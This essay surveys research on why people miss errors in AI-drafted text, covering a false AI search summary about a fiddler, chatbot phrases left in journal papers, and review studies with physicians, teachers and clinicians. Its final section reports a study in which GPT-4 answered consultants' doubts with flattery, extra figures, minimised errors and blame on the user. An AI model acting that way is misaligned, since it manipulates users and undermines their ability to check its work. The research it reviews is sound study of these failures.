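In December 2025 the Sipekne'katik First Nation, an Indigenous community in Nova Scotia, cancelled a concert by the fiddler Ashley MacIsaac. The Canadian Press' *AI-generated content wrongly accuses fiddler Ashley MacIsaac of being sex offender* (2025) reports that the community had confronted him with an AI-generated Google summary that falsely said he had convictions for sexual assault, internet luring and other offences. In Mixmag's *Canadian artist's gig cancelled after AI wrongly identifies him*, MacIsaac says the chief wrote that the community could not have him there "due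 to your past criminal convictions".

Godin says in *AI misinformation leads to 'mistaken identity,' concert cancellation for Cape Breton fiddler* that the information was about another person, from Newfoundland. This repeated the Waldegrave error, with far worse consequences. The summary came from Google's AI Overviews, which composes a paragraph from web pages and shows it with links in the search results. Web access did not prevent the error, because the software attached information about one person to another person's name. Anyone who had opened the underlying pages and compared home towns would probably have noticed the mistake.

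The First Nation later apologised publicly. MacIsaac sued Google in February 2026 for at least 1.5 million dollars, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*. Google did not comment on the suit, but a spokesperson had said in December that the company uses such misreadings of web content to improve its systems. *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac pulls Google defamation lawsuit* (Powless, 2026) reports that MacIsaac ended the case with a notice filed on 29 July. The court therefore never ruled on who was responsible for the summary.

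*Copy, paste, and embarrass yourself* (Pesquisa FAPESP, 2025) describes a milder case. A journal asked Jacqueline Ewart, a professor of communication in Australia, to review an article on community radio, and she found that it credited her with a study she had never written. She recommended rejection because she believed the authors had written the article with AI. Another journal published it anyway, with one word of the title changed. One of the authors said he had used AI tools only to review the English, so the origin of the false reference is unproven. Ewart recognised the error immediately because the reference named her. Another reviewer would have had to search for the study and, on not finding it, might have assumed the database was incomplete.

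### Gendered wording in reference letters

A letter of recommendation consists largely of praise, which a CV can neither confirm nor refute. *Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model* (2023) tested whether the praise depended on the candidate's gender. The researchers collected letters from ChatGPT and Alpaca, an openly available model, using two kinds of prompt. One gave only a simple description of the candidate. The other also included the candidate's personal information and experience, as a real request usually would.

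"Kelly is a Warm Person, Joseph is a Role Model" compared AI-generated reference letters for men and women by their wording, their style and the content that the models had invented, and found significant gender bias. The title illustrates the difference in wording. A referee could honestly use either phrase about the same candidate, but a selection panel may well prefer a role model to a warm person.

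A referee who checked Kelly's letter against her CV would find no false claim in those words. A reader can detect the bias only by comparing many drafts, as with the behaviour plans that Common Sense Media tested.

Developers have since replaced both models, so only a new test could show whether current chatbots write such letters the same way. Giving a chatbot the person's full CV might reduce invented content, but the chatbot would still choose the adjectives used to describe them.

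### A paper that opened with the chatbot's reply

In March 2024, readers noticed a paper on lithium batteries in *Surfaces and Interfaces*, a journal from the large scientific publisher Elsevier. Its introduction began with "Certainly, here is a possible introduction for your topic". The rest of the sentence gave ordinary reasons why lithium metal batteries are promising. In *Suspected Undeclared Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Academic Literature*, Glynn (2024) infers that the authors had asked a chatbot for an introduction and copied its preamble along with the text.

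Elsevier allowed authors to draft with language models if they declared it. According to Horizons' *Smelling a rat with AI* (2024), these authors had not declared their use. Guillaume Cabanac, a computer scientist who looks for suspect papers, publicly asked how the co-authors, editor-in-chief, reviewers and typesetters could all have missed the line. Harris (2024) reproduces his post.

The number of these people who could have seen the line depends on when it entered the paper. The Scholarly Kitchen's *The Latest Crisis* (2024), by the publisher David Crotty, points out that authors can add text during revision, after acceptance or even to the page proofs. If the line was in the first submission, everyone on Cabanac's list had a chance to see it. But reviewers of a revised version may read only the passages they asked the authors to change. Many journals send typesetting to outside firms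 and do not reread the final pages closely. In the comments, a copy-editor adds that copy-editors are often the first to read a manuscript from beginning to end, and that large publishers no longer pay for this work.

The authors are harder to excuse, since they would normally have received the proofs. Crotty recalled in the same discussion that they had blamed a copying mistake, saying they had asked ChatGPT for a summary, decided not to use it, and then pasted it in by accident. Another commenter had seen no such statement from them.

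After the opening line drew attention, closer reading revealed images copied from an earlier paper by the same group, and the journal retracted the article, Pesquisa FAPESP reports. Later, a *PLOS ONE* article on teaching was found to contain "regenerate response", the label of a ChatGPT button. The journal's integrity team could not verify 18 of the article's references, and found that the ethical approval documents were dated after the researchers had recruited their participants. In both cases, an easily recognised phrase led investigators to much less visible faults.

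Leftover chatbot phrases are rare. Crotty searched a curated database of about 5.7 million articles published after ChatGPT's release and found "Certainly, here is" in ten, eight of which were about ChatGPT. Glynn searched more widely, including obscure journals, and had collected 500 suspect articles and conference papers by November 2024. Almost a third contained "Certainly, here", but he found many of the papers by searching for such wording, so that share does not show how common the phrase is in science. Neither search could detect papers whose authors had deleted the chatbot's greeting.

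Nearly half of the papers in Glynn's collection also referred to the model's last update or the date its training text ended. These references matter more to the accuracy of an introduction, because an introduction has to tell readers what others have found and what remains unknown, and a model without recent sources may describe a gap that someone has since filled. An article on a possible treatment for COVID-19 called the clinical evidence limited "as of my last knowledge update in September 2023". The journal later issued an erratum but left the chatbot's sentence in the article.

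## How many errors do reviewers miss?

The battery paper's authors missed the chatbot's greeting, and perhaps so did everyone who handled the manuscript after them. Their catch rate is unknown, because they may have corrected dozens of other mistakes that readers never saw. Researchers avoid this problem by using errors they know in advance. Most who have done this with AI output worked in medicine, and one team studied school grading. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026), a study of automated checks on clinical notes, gives a range of about 25% to 92% for the published catch rates of human readers, depending on the task.

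### Four faulty replies to patients

Many American clinics let patients message their doctors through a website called a patient portal. More than 100 health systems use AI to help clinicians with these messages, according to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*. In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) tested how well doctors review AI-drafted replies. Each doctor received a finished draft and had to decide whether it could be sent, much as a teacher decides whether to approve a lesson plan.

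In the simulation, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington read 18 patient messages, each with an AI-drafted reply they could edit before "sending". Four of the drafts contained errors. One misspelt the name of a medicine, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third missed urgent signs of a possible blood clot. The fourth gave general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

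Between 13 and 15 of the 20 physicians failed to deal properly with each of the four errors, according to the medical reference service epocrates. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the average physician missed two-thirds of the faulty drafts. One physician corrected all four. Dangerous errors were not easier to see, since only five physicians caught the ketoacidosis, and no other error was missed by more of them.

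Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unchanged. At least 65% missed the error in each one, so at least 20% of the physicians must have edited the draft but left the error in. A head teacher therefore can't assume that someone who reworded a lesson plan also checked its facts.

Two of the four drafts were wrong mainly because they did not tell the patient that the symptoms were urgent. Fox and colleagues note that the physicians caught these omissions about as often as they caught factual errors. But with two errors of each kind and 20 readers, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference.

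In a survey after the task, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance, 75% considered the drafts safe to use and 70% considered them accurate. These opinions had some basis, since 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted errors, but they did not reflect how many errors the same physicians had missed.

With only 20 physicians, the estimates are imprecise. If seven of the 20 catch an error, a standard 95% confidence interval for the catch rate among similar doctors runs from about 18% to 57%. The participants may also have been less careful than usual because they knew no patient was waiting for the reply, or more careful because researchers were watching. The most serious limit is that every physician reviewed AI drafts, so we don't know whether they would have caught more or fewer errors in a colleague's drafts.

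### A wrong score from a colleague or from a machine

An experiment with Greek teachers did include this comparison. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 teachers one exercise each, in their own subject, with a score of 5 out of 10. They told about half the teachers that a colleague had awarded the score and the rest that an AI system had. The score was always wrong. The researchers had chosen it themselves, after checking that ChatGPT made similar mistakes when grading such work.

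A list on the screen marked each of the exercise's five answers as correct or incorrect. Some teachers saw four correct answers, which deserved 8 out of 10, so the given score of 5 was too harsh. Others saw only one, which deserved 2, so the same score was too lenient. Each teacher then entered the score they thought the work should have.

Goulas and colleagues measured the distance between the teacher's score and the fair one:

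gap = |teacher's score − fair score|

A teacher who left the 5 unchanged had a gap of 3, and one who corrected it fully had a gap of 0. These were the averages:

- When the score was too harsh, the gap was 1.39 points under the colleague's label and 1.59 under the AI label.
- When the score was too lenient, the gap was 1.94 points under the colleague's label and 1.82 under the AI label.

The unadjusted difference for harsh scores is 0.20 points, or 14%. After the researchers adjusted for the teachers' subject, county, age, experience and other characteristics, it grew to 0.30 points, which is the 22% they report. For lenient scores, they found no statistically significant difference. However, the confidence interval runs from 0.6 points lower under the AI label to 0.4 points higher, which is wide enough to include an effect as large as the one for harsh scores.

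The AI label explains only a small part of the teachers' inaccuracy. They could find the fair score by counting the correct answers and doubling the total, but in all four groups the average final score was more than a point off. Some teachers may have left a weak pupil with a generous mark on purpose rather than by oversight, because some said in their comments that they also consider illness, learning difficulties and a child's circumstances at home. Moving the fair score up or down by a point did not change the finding about the label.

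The label made a clear difference to harsh scores among teachers younger than 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those in the humanities and those who rated their technological skills highly. The difference was small and not significant in the opposite groups. The confidence intervals of some of these groups overlap, so the researchers advise caution about concluding that enthusiasts check least.

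After the scoring, the researchers also asked the teachers how able, fair and responsible the grader seemed. They calculated that perceived ability accounts for about 73% of the label's effect on harsh scores. Asking after the scoring weakens this explanation, because a teacher who had just let a score stand might well have rated the grader more highly to justify the decision. The paper is also inconsistent, since it reports that teachers rated the human grader's ability above the AI's in both conditions but attributes the effect to higher perceived ability under the AI label.

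### Missing content and errors in medical notes

Doctors increasingly receive AI-written consultation notes and summaries of long patient records. *CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes software that flags likely errors in such summaries, and also measures how much clinicians notice without it. Three clinicians reviewed 25 documents each, working without the software in 38 of the 75 reviews. They had the source beside them, either a transcript of a doctor-patient conversation or the records of a hospital stay. They highlighted every source sentence they considered important and missing from the summary, then edited the summary.

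Working unaided, the three clinicians highlighted an average of 50.4% of the missing content, with individual rates of 70%, 63% and 20%. They also removed or rewrote 47% of the summary sentences that the source did not support. All three co-wrote the paper, so they knew what kind of fault to look for. A busy doctor who just wants to sign a note might find less.

These errors were not planted. GPT-5 labelled them by comparing the sources, the summaries and reference summaries written by people. Bedi and colleagues found that GPT-5 agreed with two independent clinicians almost as well as the clinicians agreed with each other, so its labels are usable as an answer key. But only 15% of the sentences that the unaided clinicians highlighted counted as missing content under that key. They highlighted about 33 sentences per review, and anyone who marks that many will find some of the right ones.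 The catch rate alone doesn't show how much they marked needlessly, or how much GPT-5 failed to recognise as important.

According to a second automated check, the clinicians' edits lowered the rate of missing content by about 12 percentage points. Their catch rate may therefore be below 50% if we count only the gaps they filled, and not those they only highlighted.

According to Fox and colleagues, the highest published catch rates, up to 92%, come from easier tasks. They also note that the physicians who worked with the patient messages had no source document to check against.

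The four radiologists in *RadMatch* (2026) only had to look for errors in reports. Researchers had planted up to seven in each, and the radiologists didn't know how many. In reports with five to seven planted errors, they logged an average of 4.2 errors per report. That means they caught between 60% and 84% if everything they logged was a planted error, but some entries may have concerned something else. The experiment is more informative about overcorrection. In 32 readings of reports with no planted errors, the radiologists logged only three faults, none of them significant. They also judged most of the added false findings to be clinically insignificant, although the researchers had intended every planted error to matter.

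Bergman, Liu and colleagues report a much lower figure in *Quality, consistency, and clinical safety of AI-generated versus clinician-written clinical notes*, a preprint posted in August 2026 that no journal had yet reviewed. They were all affiliated with the company whose note-writing product they evaluated. The preprint covers 385 pairs of AI-written and clinician-written notes from five countries, according to *One note in three* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026). An automated reviewer found errors in 24.4% of the AI notes, while clinicians working without its help found errors in 6.2%.

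The two numbers imply that the clinicians caught a quarter of the faulty notes only if the automated reviewer was right every time. *One note in three* includes a test that shows how much such counts depend on the reviewer's instructions. Fox and colleagues had AI models examine 1,295 suspected errors in notes from three other products. When told to reject any suspicion they could defensibly reject, the models confirmed 9.3% of them. With a lenient instruction, the same models confirmed 79.0% on the same notes. The clinicians in the vendor's study may have missed many errors, or they may have seen the same passages and considered them harmless. Fox and colleagues also have a commercial interest, since they build evaluation tools, but their instructions and verdicts are public.

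*For the record*, a review of software that turns speech into clinical notes, cites evidence that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word often turns its sentence into nonsense, which helps the reader notice it. But a sentence containing a language model's mistake usually still makes sense, as the claim about the second bulb did, so human review may not work as well on its drafts.

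### The catch rates together

| Study | Participants | Task and errors | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care physicians | Edit or send 18 drafted replies to patients, four of them with planted errors | About one-third caught; one physician caught all four | No comparison with replies written by people |
| Goulas and colleagues | 1,339 Greek teachers | Rescore one exercise whose given score was wrong by three points | Harsh: 1.39 points off under a colleague's label, 1.59 under the AI label. Lenient: 1.94 and 1.82 | One score per teacher, with correct and incorrect answers already marked |
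| Bedi and colleagues | Three clinicians, 38 unaided reviews | Find important content missing from AI summaries, as labelled by GPT-5 | 50.4% found; 20% to 70% per clinician | The clinicians were co-authors, and a model supplied the answer key |
| *RadMatch* | Four radiologists | Log the errors in reports with zero to seven planted errors | 4.2 logged where there were five to seven | Some logged errors may not be planted ones |
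| Bergman and colleagues | Clinicians reviewing a vendor's notes | Judge AI notes whose true errors nobody knew | 6.2% of notes flagged, against 24.4% by an automated reviewer | Not a catch rate; the vendor tested its own product |

Averaging these results would be a mistake because the experiments differ in what counts as an error, whether the reader had a source to compare with and, most importantly, whether the reader's job was to find faults or to get a document approved. A teacher with a lesson plan is nearly always trying to get it approved. Of the experiments in the table, only the one with patient messages gave reviewers that job and included planted errors.

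### What a missing control group hides

Biro and colleagues' result doesn't show whether the physicians missed errors because AI had drafted the replies, since nobody in the study reviewed a nurse's reply. If the physicians had also missed two-thirds of the same four errors in replies written by a nurse, the problem would lie mostly in how doctors review messages, and AI would play only a small part. If they had missed only a quarter of the nurse's errors, something about AI drafts would have made them less careful.

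The Greek experiment had such a control group, and its result for harsh scores is much closer to the first explanation. More than four-fifths of the gap under the AI label also appeared under the colleague's label. However, the researchers changed only the label, so the experiment does not measure the effect of real differences in wording and kinds of mistakes between AI drafts and colleagues' drafts.

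For someone deciding whether to use a chatbot at all, the more important comparison is with physicians who write their own replies. They would have to work out what might be wrong with the sick child without a draft. Perhaps 18 of the 20 would have thought of ketoacidosis, or perhaps only eight. Because no group answered the messages from scratch, the harm done by the drafts is unknown. The drafts could even have helped on balance if they included useful advice that a hurried doctor would have left out.

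People make mistakes too. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries*, which used simulated patient records, clinicians found 11 inaccuracies in the AI-written summaries and apparently 12 in those written by their peers. Fox and colleagues had a model compare 98 clinician-written notes from two public collections with transcripts of the consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy, with averages of about 11 per note in one collection and about 7 in the other. Their standard was strict, since a good short note may leave things out deliberately. *One note in three* cites a vendor's comparison that found invented content in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same encounters. Readers who see an alarming figure about AI drafts should look for the matching figure about human ones.

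A control group matters less to the teacher with the circuit plan. If she misses the false claim about the second bulb, her pupils will learn it whether or not she would have missed it in a colleague's plan.

### From patient messages to lesson plans

The Greek teachers judged a single score, as did the radiologists in a mammogram experiment described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, who gave each image one rating. A data-checking experiment with 2,784 participants also involved no drafted document. A reviewer of a single score already knows which claim to check, but a reviewer of a lesson plan or an introduction first has to find the doubtful claim among several dozen others. When the fault is missing content, there is no sentence to check. The experiments with patient replies and medical summaries included this search for faults, so they are better guides to reviewing drafts, although all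 their participants were clinicians.

None of the experiments in the table used a lesson plan or a formal introduction. Goulas and colleagues argue that experts who miss visible grading errors are even less likely to detect subtler flaws in AI-generated teaching material, and Megalokonomou told Monash Business School that the same pattern "could apply" to lesson planning. Their experiment did not test this, but the concern is reasonable, and 48% of the teachers who took part said they used AI at least weekly to prepare lessons. The AI label made a measurable difference only when the score was too harsh, and a factual error in a lesson plan, such as a false statement about electric current, is neither harsh nor lenient. Teachers also have chances to find errors that a grader lacks, because they may try the activity beforehand or a pupil may point out that both bulbs are equally bright.

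Without a direct test, we can still use the physicians' catch rate to illustrate what it would mean for a whole document. The circuit plan has three faults, including the missing warning about short circuits. If the teacher had a one-in-three chance of catching each fault, independently of the others, she would correct all three about 4% of the time and miss all three about 30% of the time. Her real chances will differ from fault to fault, since the missing lead is much easier to find than the error about the second bulb.

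## Why do reviewers miss errors in a well-written draft?

Fifteen of the 20 physicians in the patient-message experiment missed the error in the draft that overlooked a child's diabetic ketoacidosis. Medical schools teach the signs of that condition, so most of the fifteen would probably have recognised them in an exam. Ignorance explains some missed errors, such as the languages teacher's mistake about the second bulb, but reviewers also miss errors they know enough to find. For decades before chatbots existed, psychologists studied such lapses in pilots, luggage screeners and people answering trivia questions. Few of their experiments have an equivalent that uses text from a language model.

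### Trust in a machine that is usually right

Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who helped to establish the idea of automation bias in the 1990s, tested whether an automated aid makes people look less at the evidence in front of them in a 1999 experiment with Mark Burdick. They gave students a simulated flight task with a set of gauges. Some also had an aid that announced when something needed a response. The students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid usually was. When the aid failed to announce an event, students who had it missed the event about 41% of the time, while students who had only the gauges missed about 3% of the same events. When the aid recommended something that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

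People seem to become less watchful when a system performs consistently. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh reported in 1993 on people who flew a simulated aircraft while software monitored the engines. Participants noticed about a third of the faults the software missed when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when its reliability varied.

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed this research in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) and concluded that attention plays the central role. People with several tasks watch the machine less and the other tasks more, which the researchers call complacency. They found automation bias in both experts and beginners, and in both teams and individuals, and concluded that neither training nor instructions prevent it. If that holds for drafts too, telling a teacher to be careful will not be enough to prevent it.

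All of this work concerned instruments and alarms. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) tested the link between a system's track record and people's trust in it, using generative AI and 577 participants. The more errors participants saw, the less they used the system. Errors on easy tasks did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones.

A reviewer's impression of a chatbot's record can be wrong in two ways. It includes only the errors she noticed, so she remembers each error she missed as a correct claim. The physicians who trusted the AI after missing most of the faulty drafts may have formed their opinion this way. The record may also come from another subject. After seeing forty accurate worksheets on French verbs, the languages teacher still knows little about how well the same chatbot explains electric current.

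### Errors that seldom occur

As models improve, reviewers see fewer errors, and people are bad at finding things they rarely see. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had volunteers look for a tool among overlapping, half-transparent photographs. They missed a far larger share of the tools when few of the pictures contained one. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect.

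In a talk reported by the Boston radio station WBUR (2011), Jeremy Wolfe gave an example based on his laboratory experiments. A typical searcher misses about four of 20 X-rayed bags containing weapons when they are in a stack of 40, but eight or nine when the same bags are in a stack of 1,000.

People are also more likely to miss kinds of targets that rarely appear. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes data from a game in which players search luggage for 78 illegal items. Players found items that appeared in more than 1% of bags 92% of the time, but they found the 30 rarest items, each of which appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags, only 27% of the time. Similarly, a teacher who often corrects timings in AI-drafted lesson plans could still overlook the first book that the AI invents.

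Two changes in how people search appear to make them miss rare targets. Cox (2026) explains in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that searchers who rarely find anything demand stronger evidence before they report a target, and give up sooner when they have not seen one. Demanding stronger evidence also reduces false alarms, so a reviewer who did this would overcorrect less often. Some of the misses may be due to haste. In one later experiment, people who could take back their last answer caught many of their own mistakes, and the researchers doubted that rarity always causes high miss rates.

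When a better model writes the drafts, a reviewer lets through fewer errors in total, even though she is more likely to miss each one. The same happens when a searcher checks 1,000 bags for weapons. If half the bags contain weapons, he misses one in five, or 100 of the 500. If only 2% do, he misses eight or nine of the 20. There are 25 times fewer weapons in the second case, but the number he misses falls only by a factor of about 12.

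These figures come from experiments with pictures, not prose. The percentages will not apply to prose, because a false date looks like any other date, while a weapon in an X-ray can be recognized by sight. Some support comes from medicine. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites work by Heudel and colleagues, who report that automation bias is especially strong in ambiguous or rare cases and under time pressure.

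### Knowing the truth and reading past the error

When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, most people answer "two", although they know the story is about Noah. Erickson and Mattson described this lapse, now called the Moses illusion, in 1981. They had told participants that some questions might contain errors, and many still answered. The illusion depends on the wrong person resembling the right one. Moses, like Noah, is an Old Testament figure with a story about water, and hardly anyone would miss the error if the question named Richard Nixon instead.

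Knowledge neglect is psychologists' term for the failure to apply what one knows to what one is reading. A common explanation is that readers match a sentence only roughly with what they remember and move on if most of it fits. Rough matching is usually sensible, because people often misspeak and a listener who stopped at every slip could hardly hold a conversation. But it works badly for a reviewer, who needs to notice the one word that does not fit.

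The errors in AI drafts are often of the Moses kind. A language model chooses words that are likely in their context, so its wrong words tend to be closely related to the right ones. The biographies that Min and colleagues checked changed a Pitcher of the Week award to Pitcher of the Year, and gave one Waldegrave another Waldegrave's grandfather. Suppose the hydrologist's draft says his speaker's work builds on Henry Darcy's experiments with sand filters in Lyon in the 1850s. The hydrologist knows that Darcy worked in Dijon, but he may well miss the error because the name, the sand and the decade are all correct, and Lyon is also a city in eastern France.

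Researchers wrote the questions in the classic experiments, so the link to AI drafts is an inference. The patient-message experiment is at least consistent with that inference. One of its planted errors was a misspelt medicine, and a physician reading for the gist would see the medicine the writer meant. However, the experiment did not test what the physicians knew, so it can't distinguish knowledge neglect from ignorance or haste.

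### Polished writing

Readers have long treated careful writing as a sign of careful work, because someone who wrote two tidy pages had probably also taken some care over their content. That inference no longer holds when a chatbot can turn careless notes into tidy pages with no effort from the author.

Atlassian, which sells teamwork software, tested whether polished writing hides flaws. It randomly assigned 903 office workers to one of three versions of a proposal to reduce requests to an IT help desk. The first version was rough. The second had been polished by AI, which corrected the grammar, added formatting and replaced plain words with business language. The third was the polished version with the label "Status: Early Draft" and a request for feedback.

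Every version of the proposal, which was for a self-help website, had the same two planted errors. It had no plan for getting employees to use the site, and it measured success by visits to the site instead of requests to the help desk. Readers of the polished version were 22% less likely than readers of the rough one to report the first error and 15% less likely to report the second. They were also 18% less willing to give feedback.

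Atlassian gives these reductions only in relative terms. If half the readers of the rough version found the missing plan, a 22% reduction means that 39% of the polished version's readers did, a drop of 11 percentage points. If one in ten found it, the drop is only about two points. Atlassian also used a language model to classify the readers' written answers, which could have introduced errors.

The readers in this experiment spent 62% more time on the polished version and read it 31% more slowly, so they were not skimming it. Slower reading explains only part of the extra time, so the polished version was probably longer too, and the additional business language may have hidden the flaws. Its readers were also 2.5 times as likely to consider the document highly finalised, and people may hold back criticism of problems they have noticed if a document looks finished. The experiment can't show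 whether readers failed to see a flaw or just didn't mention it.

The label gives some support to the second explanation. Atlassian says it removed almost all of the effect, even though the polished text stayed the same. The share of readers who considered the document highly finalised fell from 37% to 21%. The label came with an explicit request for feedback, so it is unclear which of the two caused the drop.

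Younger and entry-level workers found far fewer flaws in the polished version, but polish made no meaningful difference for managers or people aged 46 and over. This is one company's own study on a subject its customers care about, with no published confidence intervals or outside review. It is also the most direct test of whether AI's fluent style hides mistakes, and it used text that AI had rewritten. However, the proposal's ideas were already in the rough notes, so the study did not test errors that a model had introduced.

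### What a check costs

A reviewer also has a practical reason not to look things up. Suppose that checking one claim takes the languages teacher two minutes. Checking 40 claims would take 80 minutes, for a lesson that lasts 50. She has to choose, and a simple rule describes a sensible choice. She should check a claim if

p × h > c

where p is the probability that the claim is wrong, h is the time she would willingly spend to keep such an error out of her lesson, and c is the time the check takes. If she believes that one claim in a hundred is wrong, a two-minute check makes sense only for an error that she would spend more than 200 minutes to avoid. If she believes that one in ten is wrong, the threshold falls to 20 minutes. Anything that lowers her estimate of p, such as a good record or a polished page, therefore makes skipping the check look reasonable.

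Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this kind of reasoning in 2023, in five experiments with 731 people. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. How often they accepted a wrong suggestion depended on the difficulty of the maze, the effort needed to follow the AI's explanation and the money they could earn. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) reports that, in such research, explanations can increase over-reliance but reduce it when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. In a draft, a link that opens at the right paragraph of the speaker's CV makes a claim easy to check, while a link to a university's home page leaves the hydrologist with nearly as much searching as before.

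Lyell and Coiera call the mental work that a check requires "verification complexity". In a 2017 review of 40 studies, they found automation bias even in people doing a single task, contrary to the common view that it arises only when people are juggling several. These were typically tasks in which people had to diagnose a problem and verification complexity was high. Only six of the studies came from health care, and few reported a statistical comparison with people who had no automated help. The finding matters for drafts because a teacher who is checking one and doing nothing else could still be prone to the bias.

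Harder tasks do not always lead to more errors. In *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, Lyell and colleagues tested software that warns of dangerous prescriptions. Participants missed errors that the software had not flagged and acted on incorrect warnings. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, neither more complex prescriptions nor interruptions increased either kind of mistake. Correct warnings greatly reduced prescribing errors.

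The maze and prescribing experiments used no generated prose. In a lesson plan, some claims take more effort to check than others. Counting leads, for example, takes far less time than looking up how electric current behaves. If the plan leaves something out, the teacher can't estimate the effort of checking it, because she hasn't thought of it.

### Checking 2,784 people's corrections

*Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested several of these explanations together in the largest experiment on how people correct AI suggestions. The researchers recruited 2,784 people in the United States through Prolific, a website that pays volunteers to take part in research. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports on greenhouse gas emissions. Above each table was a value for a particular year and type of emission, presented as "according to the AI", and participants were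 asked whether it was correct. The researchers had written these suggestions by hand, using the kinds of error that language models had made on the same task, so they could control which values were wrong.

The researchers varied three features of the task independently and randomly assigned each participant to one of the eight combinations. They then measured performance on the last seven tables, four with wrong values and three with correct ones.

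| What varied | The two versions | Effect on the last seven tables |
|---|---|---|
| Work needed to correct | Mark a value as incorrect, or mark it and type the right one | Having to type the value led to fewer corrections, more missed errors and less overcorrection |
| First three suggestions | All right, or all wrong | No meaningful effect |
| Bonus | None, or £0.75 for the most accurate 10% | No meaningful effect |

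The effect of having to type the right value supports the argument about effort, since people corrected less when a correction took more work. But overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% among people who had to type the value and 66% among the rest, a difference that disappeared after adjustment for the participants' characteristics. The extra work also led people to reject fewer correct values. In the abstract of the version published in the *Harvard Data Science Review* in April 2026, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2026) mention the additional missed errors but not the fall in overcorrection, so someone who read only the abstract would think that the requirement simply made people worse at the task.

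The bonus may have failed because it was small compared with the £1.95 that everyone received, and only one participant in ten could win it. The participants may also have been trying hard already, in which case more money would not have helped them with a difficult table. Money did affect reliance in the maze experiments, so this null result does not show that incentives never work.

Attitudes to AI made more difference. One week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation in what looked like an unrelated survey. Those with less favourable views caught more errors and were more accurate overall, though they also rejected more correct values. Attitude predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else that sceptics share may explain part of the result.

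The mixture of right and wrong values also favoured sceptics. With four wrong values in seven, rejecting everything without reading would have scored 57%, compared with 43% for accepting everything. A tendency to answer "incorrect" therefore raises a person's score even if they can't tell right values from wrong ones. In a lesson plan with one false claim among 40, the same tendency would mostly damage correct sentences. Beck and colleagues' result is good evidence that people who like AI miss more errors, but weaker evidence that sceptics would be better at reviewing a mostly accurate draft.

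The participants' success depended on the kind of error. They corrected 82% of values with a slip such as two confused digits, and about 77% of values taken from the wrong cell of the table. They corrected 31% of values when finding the error required understanding the rules for counting emissions, which appeared at the bottom of every screen. One value was correct, but seeing why required knowing how companies account for electricity, and only 21% of participants accepted it. Participants spent 54 seconds on wrong values and 55 on right ones, so the wrong ones did not generally make them pause.

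Participants aged 35 and over missed fewer errors than younger ones. This fits Atlassian's finding about workers over 45 and the Greek grading experiment, in which the AI label had a clear effect only on younger teachers. The three tasks have little in common, and none of the studies explains the pattern. Older people may be less impressed by AI, or may have spent more years finding mistakes in other people's work.

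The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it shows what changes people's response to a suggestion, but not how many mistakes the suggestions caused. Its participants were also paid volunteers with no stake in the emissions figures, whereas a teacher has to teach from her plan.

### Asking the chatbot whether it is sure

A reviewer who does become suspicious may ask the chatbot whether the draft is wrong, since the conversation is already open. Walsh's *How generative AI ‘persuasion bombs’ users* describes a study by Randazzo, Kellogg and colleagues of what happened when 72 management consultants at Boston Consulting Group questioned a chatbot in this way. The consultants used OpenAI's GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers recorded all 4,339 prompts and classified the persuasive techniques in the replies.

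When a consultant questioned a recommendation, the model usually began by restating it with more statistics and supporting detail. If the consultant persisted, the replies became more emotional, with apologies, flattery and assurances of effort, but the recommendation stayed the same. After further questions, the techniques varied more. Some replies admitted an error but described it as minor. Others included long calculations, or used "we" as though the consultant and the program were partners. One blamed the consultant for not supplying the financial data.

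A colleague who answers a doubt with three new figures has normally looked them up. The model can produce those figures the same way it produced the original claim, so a longer answer is not necessarily better evidence. If the languages teacher asks whether the second bulb is really dimmer, she might receive a fluent paragraph about energy loss along the wire, which would seem to give her more reason to believe the error.

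The study has several weaknesses as evidence about reviewing drafts. Stephen Downes, a Canadian specialist in online learning, objects that GPT-4 dates from 2023 and that the business case may have had no correct answer. If it had none, GPT-4 was not clearly wrong to defend its recommendation. Walsh doesn't say how many consultants accepted a bad recommendation because of the model's replies. The participant counts also differ, with Stackpole (2026) reporting 244 in *LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* and Walsh counting the 72 who tried to validate the model's output. If the 72 belong to the 244, fewer than a third of the consultants tried to validate it.

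Chatbots also make the opposite mistake, apologising and withdrawing a correct answer when a user insists it is wrong. Developers have worked on both faults since 2023, and current models may respond quite differently to a challenge. In either case, the reply depends partly on how the user worded the question, so the reviewer still needs to check the answer against a textbook.

Talking to a model may also raise confidence without improving judgement. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* cites a study by Ong and colleagues in which clinicians worked on difficult eye cases with and without a conversational AI. They felt more confident and found the work less tiring with the AI, even when they had changed a correct answer to an incorrect one. In about a third of cases, their confidence rose without justification.

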